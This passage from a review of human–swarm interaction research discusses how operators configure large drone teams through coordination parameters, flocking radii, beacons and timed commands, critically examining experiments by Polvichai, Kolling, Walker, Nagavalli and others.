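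These findings conflict when an operator has both low spatial ability, which would call for more automation, and poor attentional control, which would mean that more automation brings no benefit. They are also averages over groups, and one of the two measures is a self-rating. A practice run at two levels of automation before a mission would probably be a better guide than either test score to what suits a particular operator.

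Gaming experience is similarly hard to interpret. Frequent players were better at surrounding moving targets in the RoboLeader experiment, and Cummings and colleagues found that people with gaming experience tended to collaborate more with the planner. Cummings and colleagues see implications for both selecting and training operators, but the case for training is weaker because it depends on games teaching people to divide their attention, which training could then do for everyone. People with good attentional control may instead simply enjoy games more, in which case gaming experience might help in choosing operators but would be a poor basis for training them.

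## Coordination parameters: configuring large drone teams and flocks

The weights in the MIT planner applied to goals that an operator would recognise, such as tracking targets or saving fuel. Other parameters in a robot group's software control how the robots interact, such as how far a message travels, how well suited a drone must be before it accepts a job, or how close a neighbour may come. An operator can change one of these to alter the whole group's behaviour without specifying a place, task or goal.

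### How two hundred drones divide the work

*Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams* (Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, 2006) describes wide-area-search munitions, a cross between a drone and a guided weapon that can attack, search, scout and relay radio messages. The Air Force sponsors imagined a small number of operators controlling hundreds or even thousands of them in the air, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment*. In *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004) demonstrated their coordination software with a team of 200.

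*Modeling Team Performance for Coordination Configurations of Large Multi-Agent Teams* (Polvichai, 2007) describes teams whose members coordinate using a library of plan templates. Each template has a sub-goal, the conditions that must hold before the plan starts, the roles it needs and a reward for completing it. A drone starts a plan itself once it knows that the conditions hold, so an operator doesn't have to call the plan as a RoboFlag player calls a play. The drone learns about most conditions from other drones, which pass on what they sense to a few neighbours in small packets called tokens. Drones also exchange messages to fill roles and resolve conflicts between plans.

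Polvichai lists 16 parameters for a basic version of the system. Twelve describe the team and its surroundings, such as the number of drones (10 to 1,000) and the number of neighbours each is linked to. The operator can change the other four.

| Setting | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Role threshold | how much of the required capability a drone needs before it can take a role |
| Instantiation rule | whether a drone starts a plan whenever it can, only if it has sensed one of the conditions itself, or with a certain probability |
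| Instantiation rate | that probability, for each time step |
| Time to live | how many times drones pass on a piece of information before they delete it |

### Why tuning one setting at a time fails

Suppose a plan has five conditions, and news of each one has a 50% chance of reaching any given drone. If each piece of news spreads independently, the chance that a drone knows about all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so about six drones in a team of 200 can start the plan. If the operator raises the time to live so that each piece of news has a 60% chance of reaching a drone, the chance of knowing about all five rises to 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and about 16 drones can start the plan.

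If every drone starts a plan whenever it can, the team may now have 16 copies of the same plan to sort out. The operator could switch to the probabilistic rule and choose a low instantiation rate. But a rate that suits 16 informed drones may be too low if the radio links get worse and only six drones get the information. The right value of one setting therefore depends on another setting and on how well the radio links are working.

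Polvichai illustrates the choice with figures for a team of 200 in four configurations. The codes 0 and 1 stand for two of the instantiation rules, and all other settings are the same.

| Role threshold | Instantiation rule | Reward | Messages per drone | Conflicts between plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 76 | 230 | 116 |
| 10 | 0 | 85 | 302 | 145 |
| 50 | 1 | 75 | 265 | 117 |
| 10 | 1 | 81 | 242 | 79 |

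Lowering the threshold leads to more messages and conflicts under rule 0 but fewer of both under rule 1, so an operator who had learned its effect under one rule would be wrong about it under the other. None of the four configurations is best overall, since the first needs the fewest messages, the second earns the most reward and the fourth has the fewest conflicts.

Polvichai, Scerri and Lewis (2008), in *An Approach to Online Optimization of Heuristic Coordination Algorithms*, tested whether simple rules of thumb could capture such effects. They gave 30,000 cases with 14 inputs to a program that derives if-then rules from data. It produced 573 rules, too many for an operator to remember during a mission, and these correctly predicted whether performance would be low, medium, high or very high only 74.2% of the time.

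### Learning the effects from simulated missions

Polvichai and colleagues used a neural network, which they could fit to examples of settings and results. The examples came from TokenSim, a fast simulator of team coordination. They fixed 17 of its 49 settings and varied the rest, including the share of messages lost and how long an unfilled role waits before the software offers it again. More than ten computers ran 20,767 configurations over almost two months.

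Each configuration ran 30 times, because the same settings give different results depending on chance events, such as which drone notices something first. An ordinary neural network gives one fixed output for each set of inputs, so it would not show this variation. Polvichai and colleagues therefore added five inputs that receive new random numbers every time the network runs. If a configuration does well in 80% of missions and badly in 20%, a well-trained network predicts a good result in about 80% of its runs and a bad one in the rest. Running the network 100 times with the same settings then shows the range of results to expect.

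To train the network, the researchers started with 2,000 copies with random connection strengths. They compared the spread and average of each copy's predictions with the simulated results and kept the best 100. They then produced 1,900 new copies by recombining and slightly altering those 100. Repeating this process many times reduced the error to about 20%. The final network followed the general trends in the data reasonably well, but it often overestimated the variation where results varied a lot.

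Two choices in the simulations limit which problems an operator can foresee using the network. First, Polvichai saved time by abandoning configurations whose first run took too long. Those runs may have been slow because the drones exchanged many messages. If so, the data are thinnest for the settings most likely to overload a real team. Second, TokenSim counted messages but gave every team unlimited radio bandwidth, so heavy traffic never delayed important messages, as it could on a real radio link.

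### Asking for a result instead of a setting

The operator can use the trained network forward or backward. To use it forward, the operator moves sliders for the settings and sees the predicted range of results for four measures: messages, plans started, reward, and how much separate sensor information the team combined. To use it backward, the operator ticks a measure, asks for more or less of it, and gets ten configurations that should achieve this. One might have a higher predicted average and another a more certain result.

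Formally, the search looks for

best settings = arg max over *c* of *f*(*M*(*s*, *c*))

where *s* describes the team and its surroundings, *c* is a set of values for the adjustable settings, *M* is the network's prediction of the results, and *f* scores those results by the operator's preferences. "Arg max" means the value of *c* that gives the highest score. The score is a weighted sum, as in the MIT planner, but the weights now apply to predicted results of the whole team's behaviour and not to the merits of a particular plan.

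An operator can do all this before launch or while the team is working. At the start of an emergency, for example, the operator might want fast action and accept heavy radio traffic, and later ask for less traffic. The software then sends the new values to every drone. *Using a Dynamic Neural Network to Model Team Performance* (Polvichai, Scerri and Sycara, 2006) had already reported preliminary results for configuring and controlling a team this way.

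Polvichai and colleagues tested the tool on eight randomly chosen configurations, with TokenSim simulating the drones. When the user asked for one measure to go up or down, the measure moved in the requested direction in 52 of 64 cases, although their breakdown adds up to 53. A random change would presumably do so about half of the time, so the tool was clearly better than guessing. In the failed cases, measures that should have risen fell by 24% on average, and measures that should have fallen rose by an average of 115%, or 29% without one extreme case.

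When the user asked for changes in two or more measures at once, the tool succeeded in 141 of 160 cases (88%), compared with 81% for single requests. This is odd, because combined requests are harder. Polvichai's dissertation describes only 64 combined requests, eight for each of eight configurations, so the 160 cases probably count individual measures. The tool may therefore have fully met well under 88% of the combined requests.

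These results show that the network had captured much of how TokenSim behaves. They are weak evidence about real drones, because the training data and the test came from the same simulator. Polvichai and colleagues also had to slow the simulation so the user had time to request changes, and they report no experiment on how well operators work with the tool.

An operator would depend heavily on the tool. Polvichai suggests that software could watch the mission and recommend new settings. If the radio link weakened and drones could pass each piece of information on only twice, the software might suggest lowering the role threshold, raising the instantiation rate, or letting drones start a plan only if they had sensed one of its conditions themselves. The operator could approve or reject the suggestion but would have little basis for either choice. The operator also has to enter values that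 describe the surroundings, such as the rate of lost messages. If that rate is too low, the tool will recommend settings for a more reliable network than the drones have, and its predicted results will look just as precise as if the rate were correct.

### A flock with three zones

A group with far fewer settings can be hard to predict too. Iain Couzin and colleagues built a well-known model of animal groups, such as schools of fish, in which each individual reacts only to its neighbours. Three radii define three zones around each individual. The individual moves away from neighbours in the innermost zone (repulsion), matches the direction of those in the middle zone (orientation), and moves towards those in the outer zone (attraction).

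For a robot *i*, let **v**ᵢ be an arrow of length 1 in the direction it is moving, and let **u**ᵢⱼ be an arrow of length 1 that points from robot *i* to its neighbour *j*. At each time step, the robot works out a desired direction **d**ᵢ. If any neighbours are in the repulsion zone, it reacts only to them:

**d**ᵢ = −Σ **u**ᵢⱼ, summed over neighbours in the repulsion zone

Otherwise it combines the other two zones:

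**d**ᵢ = ½ (Σ **v**ⱼ + Σ **u**ᵢⱼ), with the first sum over neighbours in the orientation zone and the second over those in the attraction zone

If only one of these two zones has neighbours in it, the robot uses that sum alone. If it has no neighbours, or the arrows cancel out, it keeps its direction. The robot then turns towards **d**ᵢ, up to a maximum turning rate and with a small random error, and moves forward at a constant speed *s*. If **c**ᵢ is its position and *τ* the length of a time step, then

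**c**ᵢ(*t* + *τ*) = **c**ᵢ(*t*) + *s* *τ* **v**ᵢ(*t* + *τ*)

Suppose a drone is flying north. Neighbour A is 3 metres to the west and flying east, and neighbour B is 8 metres to the north and flying south. The attraction zone ends at 10 metres. The table shows which way the drone steers for four choices of the other two radii.

| Repulsion zone ends at | Orientation zone ends at | Reaction to A | Reaction to B | Desired direction |
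|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 m | move towards it | move towards it | north-west |
| 1 m | 5 m | match its direction | move towards it | north-east |
| 1 m | 9 m | match its direction | match its direction | south-east |
| 4 m | 5 m | move away from it | none | east |

The neighbours are in the same places and flying in the same directions every time, but the drone would fly in four different directions. This example has only one drone reacting to two neighbours. In a flock, each neighbour also reacts to its own neighbours, so the operator cannot work out the result by following one drone.

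Kolling and colleagues report that the model produces four kinds of group behaviour. With a very narrow orientation zone, the individuals stay together but face in all directions, forming a "swarm" in the strict sense. With a somewhat wider orientation zone and a wide attraction zone, they circle an empty centre in a ring, or torus. Widening the orientation zone further makes them travel roughly in parallel while changing places within the group. At the widest settings, nearly all of them face the same way.

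Two numbers are enough to tell the ring, the swarm and parallel motion apart. Polarisation measures how far the *N* individuals agree on a direction:

polarisation = |Σ **v**ᵢ| / *N*

Polarisation is 1 if all members of the group face the same way and close to 0 in a swarm or a ring. Rotation measures the degree to which members circle the group's centre in the same direction. It is close to 1 in a ring and close to 0 in a swarm or a parallel group. The operator sets the model's radii rather than either of these numbers, and has to know from experience or simulation which radii give high polarisation.

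### The same setting, two results

For some radii, a ring and a parallel group can both persist. In a parallel group, every individual already faces the same way as its neighbours, so matching their direction changes nothing. In a ring, each individual's nearest neighbours are moving along almost the same part of the circle, and attraction to those on the far side keeps bending its path inwards. The group tends to stay in whichever formation it is already in.

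Couzin and colleagues found that when they gradually widened the orientation zone and then narrowed it again, the group's behaviour at a given width depended on whether they were widening or narrowing it. They called this collective memory. The history is stored in the positions and directions of the individuals, which have no memory of their own in the model.

This makes it hard to undo a mistake. For example, a flock of drones might be circling over a building with the orientation zone set to 4 metres. If the operator raises it to 8 metres, the drones straighten out and fly off in parallel. Setting it back to 4 may not make them circle again, because a parallel group can also persist at 4. The display would then show the original value while the drones kept flying away.

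In one flocking study that Kolling and colleagues describe, the researchers looked for parameter values at which both rings and parallel flocks could emerge, then switched between the two by steering some of the robots, without changing the parameters. Changing from a ring to a flock was easier when the steered robots influenced the others through their direction. Simulated operators did the steering, so the study shows that such a switch is possible but not that people can manage it. When Kolling and colleagues wrote, nobody had let a person switch a group between these behaviours by changing its parameters.

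### Settings with friendlier names

Some designers have tried to give operators settings that are easier to understand. Kolling and colleagues describe a simulated system in which the operator sets the "personality" of drones through four characteristics: conformity, sociability, dedication and disposition. These correspond to thresholds in the process by which drones bid for and take on targets. The operator can also mark an area of the map as hot, to suggest to nearby drones that it contains targets, or cold, to suggest that it doesn't. A drone's conformity determines whether it acts on the suggestion.

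The names probably help an operator guess which way to turn a setting, but they don't help much with how far to turn it. If conformity is too low, most drones will ignore a good tip. If it is too high, a mistaken tip will draw drones away from places that need searching. The best value depends on how often the operator is right, which the operator may not know. A word like "sociability" could also mislead, because people expect behavior from a sociable person that a bidding threshold won't produce. Neither this system nor a similar one had a user study, and only the similar one had any results.

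Kira and Potter instead let the operator set properties of the whole group, such as its radius and the greatest distance between robots. These are easier to check, because anyone with a map of the robots' positions can measure them. The robots moved as if pushed and pulled by physical forces. To get more complicated behaviour, such as splitting into two groups, Kira and Potter added virtual particles that exert forces on nearby robots. They used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the particles' positions and strengths. They tested this on a resource-defence task, first in simulation with six robots and three virtual particles, then in a laboratory with six real robots. Kolling and colleagues found no experiments with human operators using this method either.

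Group properties can also conflict. If an operator asks 100 drones to spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre, each drone has about 31,000 square metres, and neighbours will be almost 200 metres apart. The drones then cannot also keep their neighbours within 100 metres. Software that accepts both values can satisfy only one of them, and the operator needs to know which one.

### What people have tried

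Experiments in which people set these parameters still seem to be rare. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) calls parameter setting the most indirect way of guiding a swarm and cites only two works that consider it, Kira and Potter (2009) and Catellani et al. (2023). The review covers many kinds of interface in nine pages, so there may well be other work.

Barca describes two user studies, under other headings, in which people adjusted a property of a group. In one, by Macchini and colleagues, ten people used hand movements to guide four simulated drones along a path. They steered a leader and could also make the group expand or contract. All ten completed the path. In the other, six people guided a formation of small drones while the software adjusted the formation's shape and dynamics to the speed of the operator's hand. They guided the formation better when they wore a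 glove that vibrated at the fingertips.

These studies suggest that people can control a group's spacing or shape when they see or feel the effect immediately. Both involved small groups and few participants. They offer little support for asking an operator to set a time to live or an instantiation rate, whose effects are spread across hundreds of drones and may take many minutes to appear.

A language model might make this easier by translating what an operator wants into settings. If an operator typed "spread out a bit more, but stay in contact", the model could change a radius from 5 metres to 4. But the operator would be no better able to judge that number than before, and a fluent explanation could make it seem better founded than it is. It would be safer for the model to turn the sentence into requests for results, such as "more ground covered" and "no more lost messages than now",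 and leave the settings to a search like the one Polvichai and colleagues built. The operator could read and correct the requests before anything changed. Someone would still have to decide how much "a bit more" is, and the quality of the settings would depend on how accurately the search models the drones.

A useful experiment would have people run the same missions using sliders, requests for results, and free text. It should measure both how well the drones perform and whether people can predict what their changes will do. An operator who gets good results without being able to predict them will probably not notice when the system mistranslates a request.

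### Finding out that a value is wrong

During a mission, an operator may have to judge a new setting from a single noisy result. Suppose a team completes an average of 20 tasks an hour with the old setting and would complete 24 with the new one. If tasks are completed independently, the hourly count will often be four or five above or below the average. An operator who compared one hour of each would see no improvement about 30% of the time. Polvichai ran every configuration 30 times for this reason, but an operator has only one mission, during which the weather, the radio links and the number of working drones also change.

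Poor performance is also hard to diagnose because it has many possible causes. If many roles stay unfilled, the role threshold may be too high, the team may have too few suitable drones, or a bad radio link may be losing the offers. In each case the drones keep flying and the settings screen looks normal. Delays make diagnosis harder because they leave the operator with an outdated picture of the swarm, as Barca notes of slow communication in general. An impatient operator may change a second setting before the first change has taken full effect, and then be unable to tell which one made the difference.

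Designers avoid some of these problems by choosing the values themselves. According to Kolling and colleagues, most swarm parameters are still set this way. Designers can run thousands of simulations, which operators can't, but they have to guess the details of a mission that the operator will know.

Dividing the decision between the designers and the operator makes it unclear who is responsible for a bad result. In the system by Polvichai and colleagues, the designers decided which settings exist, the range of each, and what the simulator leaves out. The operator describes the surroundings, says which results matter, and picks one of ten configurations. If the team then floods its radio link, the operator will have chosen the configuration, but from a list based on a simulator in which radio links could not be flooded. To discover this, investigators would need the operator's description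 of the surroundings, the results the operator asked for, and the predictions on the screen at the time, as well as a log of the final settings.

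## Swarm commands: choosing the behaviour and the moment

An operator who cannot judge a radius or a role threshold may still be able to choose between "spread out" and "gather". Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, including several from the search-and-rescue experiments, studied such commands with simulated swarms. Operators chose behaviours by name and had to decide when to switch between them.

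### Switches, beacons and leaders

The most direct method is to switch the swarm's algorithm. Designers build a library of behaviours before the mission, and the operator picks one for the whole swarm or for the robots inside a rectangle drawn on the screen. In rendezvous, for example, robots exchange positions with their neighbours and move towards a common meeting point. In one form of dispersion, each robot works out which area is closer to it than to any other robot, moves to its centre, and repeats this as its neighbours move. The mathematical guarantees for both algorithms assume open ground, so an operator who uses these algorithms inside a building has to notice when they fail.

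A virtual beacon is a point on the map with a range and a behaviour attached. Every robot within range adopts that behaviour, and a robot within range of several beacons follows the nearest. If robots keep arriving at a wall with one gap in it, a single beacon can send all of them to the gap, while an operator who selects robots has to select each new group. Selection is better for taking one group through several steps, because the same robots stay selected as they move. Beacons can also work when the operator doesn't know where the robots are. But a misplaced beacon keeps misdirecting robots until the operator removes it.

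How strongly a beacon attracts robots matters too. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, simulated robots that choose a new base much as honeybees choose a nest: scouts recruit others to the sites they find. Without an operator, most of the 100 robots chose the best site in eight of ten environments. In the other two, about 70% committed to a worse site. Crandall and colleagues then consider an operator who knows of a coming threat that the robots cannot sense and places a beacon to draw them away. If the beacon attracts them too strongly, they search only the ground around it and settle for a poor site there. If it attracts them too weakly, they may choose an excellent site inside the threatened area. The operator can easily point to the right place, but the beacon's strength is an algorithmic parameter and much harder to judge.

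Kolling and colleagues describe two ways to control a swarm through leader robots. With explicit leadership, robots can recognise a leader and copy its heading. With tacit leadership, they cannot tell which robot is the leader, so it only shifts the average direction of the robots around it. Suppose a drone and three of its neighbours are flying north when a fourth neighbour, the leader, turns east. With explicit leadership, the drone turns 90 degrees. With tacit leadership, it turns about 14 degrees if it averages all five directions, including its own. Explicit leadership gave operators better control, but tacit leadership did better when the robots' sensors made large errors. This makes sense because a drone that misreads the leader's heading by 40 degrees copies the whole error under explicit leadership but only a fraction of it under tacit leadership.

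A steered robot can also repel its neighbours, like a predator. *Human-Swarm Interaction*, by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, cites work by Goodrich and colleagues in which leaders influenced a cohesive flock more effectively than predators did, but predators could split a flock into groups. In either role, continuous steering requires a fast radio link and much of the operator's attention.

### Foraging with 50 to 200 robots

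Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis compared two control methods, selection and beacons, in *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms* (2012). Thirty-two participants, mostly students, directed swarms of 50 to 200 simulated robots that collected information from people who appeared at random places on a map. Each person had between 1 and 50 units of information, which drained away if no robot was near. To collect everything, the swarm would have had to watch the whole map while about a third of its robots were collecting.

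After 25 minutes of training, each participant did seven five-minute missions on five maps. The maps were an open space, two rooms, scattered obstacles, a structured layout of walls, and a mix of scattered obstacles and walls whose layout participants had to discover as they went. Some participants could only select robots, and the others could only place beacons. Both groups had the same seven behaviours: stop, come to a point, leave a point, head in one direction, rendezvous, deploy (the dispersion algorithm) and wander at random. The robots had to keep a radio connection to a base station, and operators could neither see nor command any that lost it.

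The benchmark was an automatic swarm whose robots wandered at random and stopped to collect information whenever they were close enough. Over all five maps with 100 robots, this swarm scored 847 on average, compared with 779 for people who selected robots and 627 for people who placed beacons. On the four maps with obstacles, people who selected robots scored slightly higher than the benchmark, 719 to 695, and people who placed beacons scored 590.

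A later, fuller analysis by Kolling and colleagues, with more benchmarks, weakens the claim that people beat the automatic swarm among obstacles. The table shows the average share of the available information that each approach collected with 100 robots. "No commands" means the robots wandered for the whole mission, as they would if the operator did nothing. The wander-and-collect swarm is a version of the original benchmark in which robots also approached any information they detected. In the force-field swarm, walls and other robots repelled each robot, and information attracted it.

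| Map | Selecting robots | Placing beacons | No commands | Wander and collect | Force field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49.0% | 38.4% | 64.3% | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| Two rooms | 37.5% | 32.8% | 43.6% | 49.3% | 53.4% |
| Scattered obstacles | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.6% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Structured walls | 35.4% | 30.3% | 29.1% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| Obstacles and walls, unmapped | 36.5% | 33.6% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 55.6% |

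On the open map, participants would have done better by giving no commands. On the last three maps, people did not differ significantly from either wandering swarm (p > .1). A simple average over the four obstacle maps puts the wander-and-collect swarm slightly ahead of selection, at 38% to 36%. The force-field swarm outperformed people on every map. On these figures, selection roughly matched a simple rule in complex environments, mostly because the rule did much worse among obstacles, although Sycara and Lewis describe selection as superior there.

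Kolling and colleagues gave the operators general-purpose behaviours because the designers of a real swarm cannot know every mission in advance. They did not expect people to beat algorithms written for this exact task. That reasoning is fair, but the experiment did not test it. The goal never changed partway through, and the operators received no information that the robots lacked, so they had little chance to show the adaptability and outside knowledge that people are supposed to contribute.

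Skill also made a large difference. Two operators who had helped to design the interface did the same missions, one with each method. The one who selected robots collected 64% of the information on the two-room map and 60% on the structured map with 100 robots, well above the force-field swarm's averages. This was one person with one attempt at each mission, but it suggests that inexperience, as well as the commands available, contributed to the participants' poor results.

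### Which commands people gave

According to Sycara and Lewis, participants choosing from a library of algorithms often told robots to wander or to come to a point, and used dispersion somewhat less. They rarely used stop, leave or rendezvous. To gather robots, they preferred "come" to rendezvous. "Come" lets the operator choose a point on the map and see whether the robots reach it, while rendezvous sets the meeting point automatically, usually near where most of the robots already are.

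The automatic swarm's main advantage was probably that it could make many more small decisions than an operator could. About 75 people appeared in each mission. To imitate the original benchmark with beacons, an operator would have had to place a beacon at each person, switch it from "stop" to "wander" once the robots had collected everything, and then remove it, which comes to about 225 actions in 300 seconds. Participants with beacons gave an average of 39 instructions per mission, each affecting about 30 robots. Participants who selected robots gave an average of 56, each to about 10 robots.

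With beacons, people whose instructions affected more robots scored lower (correlation −0.45), and Kolling and colleagues conclude that many of the changes were harmful. A wide beacon also affects robots that wander into it, including some that were exploring usefully.

Operators did worse with larger swarms. Kolling and colleagues gave each robot in the larger swarms weaker sensors to keep total capability about the same across sizes. Between 50 and 200 robots, the share collected fell from 37% to 31% with selection and from 39% to 27% with beacons, while the wander-and-collect swarm stayed at about 35%. Participants did not give more instructions to larger swarms, because each instruction affected more robots. Control was therefore O(1) in the number of commands, even though results worsened as *n* grew.

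With 200 robots, operators who gave more instructions by selection tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.11 for 50 robots). There was no similar link between activity and score with beacons. Kolling and colleagues suspect that beacons might suit very large swarms if operators had more training, since a well-placed beacon keeps working without further commands, but this experiment does not confirm their suspicion.

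Operators may be able to combine directing robots with leaving them alone. In another experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, operators could let a dispersion algorithm spread the swarm through open space, or select parts of the swarm and send them to waypoints. They did best when they used both methods. Similarly, people in the RoboFlag experiment did best with both plays and waypoints. However, Kolling and colleagues warn that switching between levels of autonomy could weaken an operator's situation awareness, and researchers had not yet studied how people react to such switches with swarms.

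### Learning what a behaviour will do

To choose a behaviour well, the operator has to predict its effect in a particular place. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this. Participants saw a swarm scattered at random among obstacles and chose either dispersion or rendezvous to cover as much ground as possible. The choice is not obvious, because the starting positions and the obstacles affect how well each algorithm works. Over 50 trials, participants improved from about 60% correct to about 80%.

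Guessing would score 50%, so people began with little understanding and acquired a fair amount. They were still wrong about one time in five, with two behaviours to choose from and one decision per trial. Learning would also be harder for an operator on a mission, who sees the result of the chosen behaviour but not what the other would have achieved.

Sequences are much harder to choose, because seven behaviours over five steps give 7⁵ = 16,807 possible sequences, before anyone decides how long each step should last. In *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, Li, Nam and colleagues had 21 people plan sequences to get ten simulated robots past obstacles to a goal. Before the robots moved, participants listed behaviours and durations, looked at the resulting paths, and had up to four minutes per map to revise their plans. Eleven participants also had the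 option of entering only the durations and letting software find the best behaviours to fill them.

The software made little difference overall. The group that had it completed 74.2% of the maps and the group without it 76.6%, and their path lengths did not differ significantly (p = .437). People who had the software used it for only about a quarter of their sequences. If the durations they entered were too short to reach the goal, it minimised the robots' straight-line distance to the goal, which sometimes left them on the wrong side of an obstacle and made it look to users as if the software had not accounted for the obstacle. It also took up to eight seconds to respond. Frequent users found shorter paths, but they had chosen to use the software and may have been better planners anyway.

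Li and colleagues conclude that planning a sequence of behaviours in advance is harder than switching behaviours live, but their experiment did not compare the two, because both groups planned in advance. The conclusion is still probably true, since an operator who switches live can see where the swarm is before choosing the next behaviour.

### When it is better to wait

Some swarms benefit when the operator waits before giving the next command. This is called neglect benevolence, and it arises because a swarm takes time to settle and the effect of a new command depends on how far the swarm has settled.

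A one-dimensional illustration makes this easier to see. It reduces a whole group of robots to a single position *x* on a line. The group starts at 0 and heads for a goal at 10 according to the rule

d*x*/d*t* = −(*x* − goal)

so its speed equals its distance from the goal, and it slows down as it gets closer. The operator then wants the group within 0.1 of position 2 instead.

If the operator redirects the group immediately, its distance from the new goal is 2e^(−*t*), which takes ln 20, or 3.00 time units, to shrink to 0.1. If the operator leaves it alone, its position is

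*x*(*t*) = 10(1 − e^(−*t*))

and it passes 2 after only 0.22 time units. An operator who changes the goal at that moment has the group in the right place already, and it stays there.

| Time of the command | Position at that time | Total time to reach 2 (within 0.1) and stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.45 |
| 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 2.6 | 2.08 |
| 0.40 | 3.3 | 2.96 |
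| 1.00 | 6.3 | 4.77 |

Waiting helps because the group moves faster towards the old goal, which is further away. At the start, it moves at a speed of 10 towards the old goal but would move at only 2 towards the new one. However, waiting longer than about 0.41 time units gives a worse result than giving the command at the start. Waiting also helps only because the new goal, at position 2, is on the way to the old one, at position 10. If the operator wanted the group at −2, any delay would make the result worse.

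In a real swarm, many positions and headings change at once, and the swarm may never pass exactly through the formation the operator wants. The best moment to give the command is then the one from which the swarm can reach that formation soonest, and that moment may not stand out on a screen.

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the property and proved that it exists for a class of linear dynamical systems. In a linear system, the rate of change is a weighted sum of the current values and the inputs, as in the illustration, where the goal is the input. They also developed an algorithm that calculates the best time for the operator's command, and applied it to changing a swarm's formation.

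Li and colleagues later described the result as covering all linear time-invariant systems, which are linear systems whose weights stay the same over time. Even if it does, the proof establishes only that an operator should wait in some situations. The system in the illustration is linear and time-invariant, and waiting helps with a goal at 2 but not with one at −2. The operator, or an algorithm, still has to work out whether to wait in the current situation.

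Many swarms are not linear. A robot that reacts only to neighbours within range gains and loses neighbours as it moves, so the weights it gives them change. Obstacles, speed limits and rules with separate zones for repulsion and attraction also make a swarm nonlinear. Such swarms may still show neglect benevolence, but an algorithm designed for linear swarms may choose the wrong moment to send them a command.

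### Commands that arrive late

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) looked for neglect benevolence in a less tidy setting. Twenty-one people guided 40 simulated robots around an open 100-by-100-metre area to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use.

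Operators set a direction for the whole swarm, but each robot misjudged it by a random and often large amount. Every two seconds, each robot then changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. Suppose an operator orders five robots north, and their headings are off by 60 degrees to the right, 40 left, 20 right, 50 left and 30 right. If each can sense all the others, they settle on a shared heading only 4 degrees off. A new order brings the errors back, and the averaging starts again. An operator who keeps correcting the swarm's direction may therefore never see the direction it would have settled on.

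A second command, "apply constraints", pushed apart robots that were closer than 1.5 metres and pulled together those more than 3 metres apart. It spread the swarm out without letting it break up, but the extra movements disturbed the averaging, because each robot judged the others' headings by watching them move. Operators therefore had to decide when to give this command too.

Each person did one mission without delay and one in which signals took 10 seconds each way, so the effect of a command appeared on screen 20 seconds later. In another mission with the same delay, the screen also showed each robot's predicted position, calculated by extending its current course up to 20 seconds ahead. Connectivity in the table measures how well the robots' links to their neighbours held the swarm together, and is zero for a swarm in separate pieces.

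| Average | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Coverage of the areas with most targets, m² per second | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay significantly reduced the number of targets found (p = .021) and the coverage (p = .007). With the prediction, neither measure differed significantly from the condition without delay (p = .467 and .196), and Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the harm. The averages are encouraging, but with 21 people the study could easily have missed a real difference. Walker and colleagues also don't report a test directly comparing delayed missions with and without the prediction, which would show whether the display helped.

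The evidence for neglect benevolence is in the last two rows. With a delay, people waited to see what their commands had done and gave fewer of them, and the swarm held together better (p < .001). This fits the idea that frequent commands break up a swarm. But people found the most targets in the condition with the most commands and the lowest connectivity, because there they could see what the swarm was doing. The delay changed both how many commands people gave and how well they could see the swarm's behaviour, so the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of waiting.

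Walker and colleagues found that frequent, short commands gave operators more control over the swarm's direction but reduced its cohesion and coverage. They did not report that operators who gave frequent commands found fewer targets. Kolling and colleagues' survey overstates this result, reporting that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust.

They also sorted the missions by how often the operator applied the constraints after setting a new direction. When operators seldom did so, the swarm had time to settle on a heading but covered less area (p = .040). When they usually did so, the swarm covered more area but ended up further from the intended direction (p = .011). The number of targets found did not differ between the groups. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, a companion paper (Walker, Nunnally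 and colleagues, 2012), describes two different but equally successful strategies. Operators therefore had to know that waiting could help and also decide whether they needed an accurate heading or a well-spaced swarm.

### Finding the best moment

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested timing alone. Participants watched a simulated swarm move from random positions towards one formation and chose when to order it into a second, aiming to get it there as early as possible. The researchers could calculate the best moment to give the order for comparison.

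With practice, people learned to approximate the best moment. Some were shown a display of the variables on which the robots were converging, which are hard to see from the robots' movements alone. Nagavalli and colleagues found that this display could improve performance. In the one-dimensional illustration, it would be a marker moving along the line towards 2, and the operator would only have to press a button at the right moment. For a swarm of many robots, the display has to reduce a complicated pattern to something almost as simple.

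Participants nearly always gave the command too early, according to Li and colleagues. They may have been impatient or may not have seen how close the swarm was to a better starting point. Commanding early can also be sensible when the best moment is uncertain. In the illustration, a command that comes too early never makes the total longer than 3.00 time units, but with a late command the total can keep growing for as long as the operator waits.

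Participants were also told in advance that the swarm was working properly and which formation came next. On a mission, a swarm that is slowly settling may look much like one that is stuck behind a wall or has lost part of its radio network. The operator should leave the settling swarm alone but help the stuck one immediately. An operator trained to expect neglect benevolence could easily wait too long for a swarm that will not recover by itself.

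## Displays: what an operator can tell about a swarm

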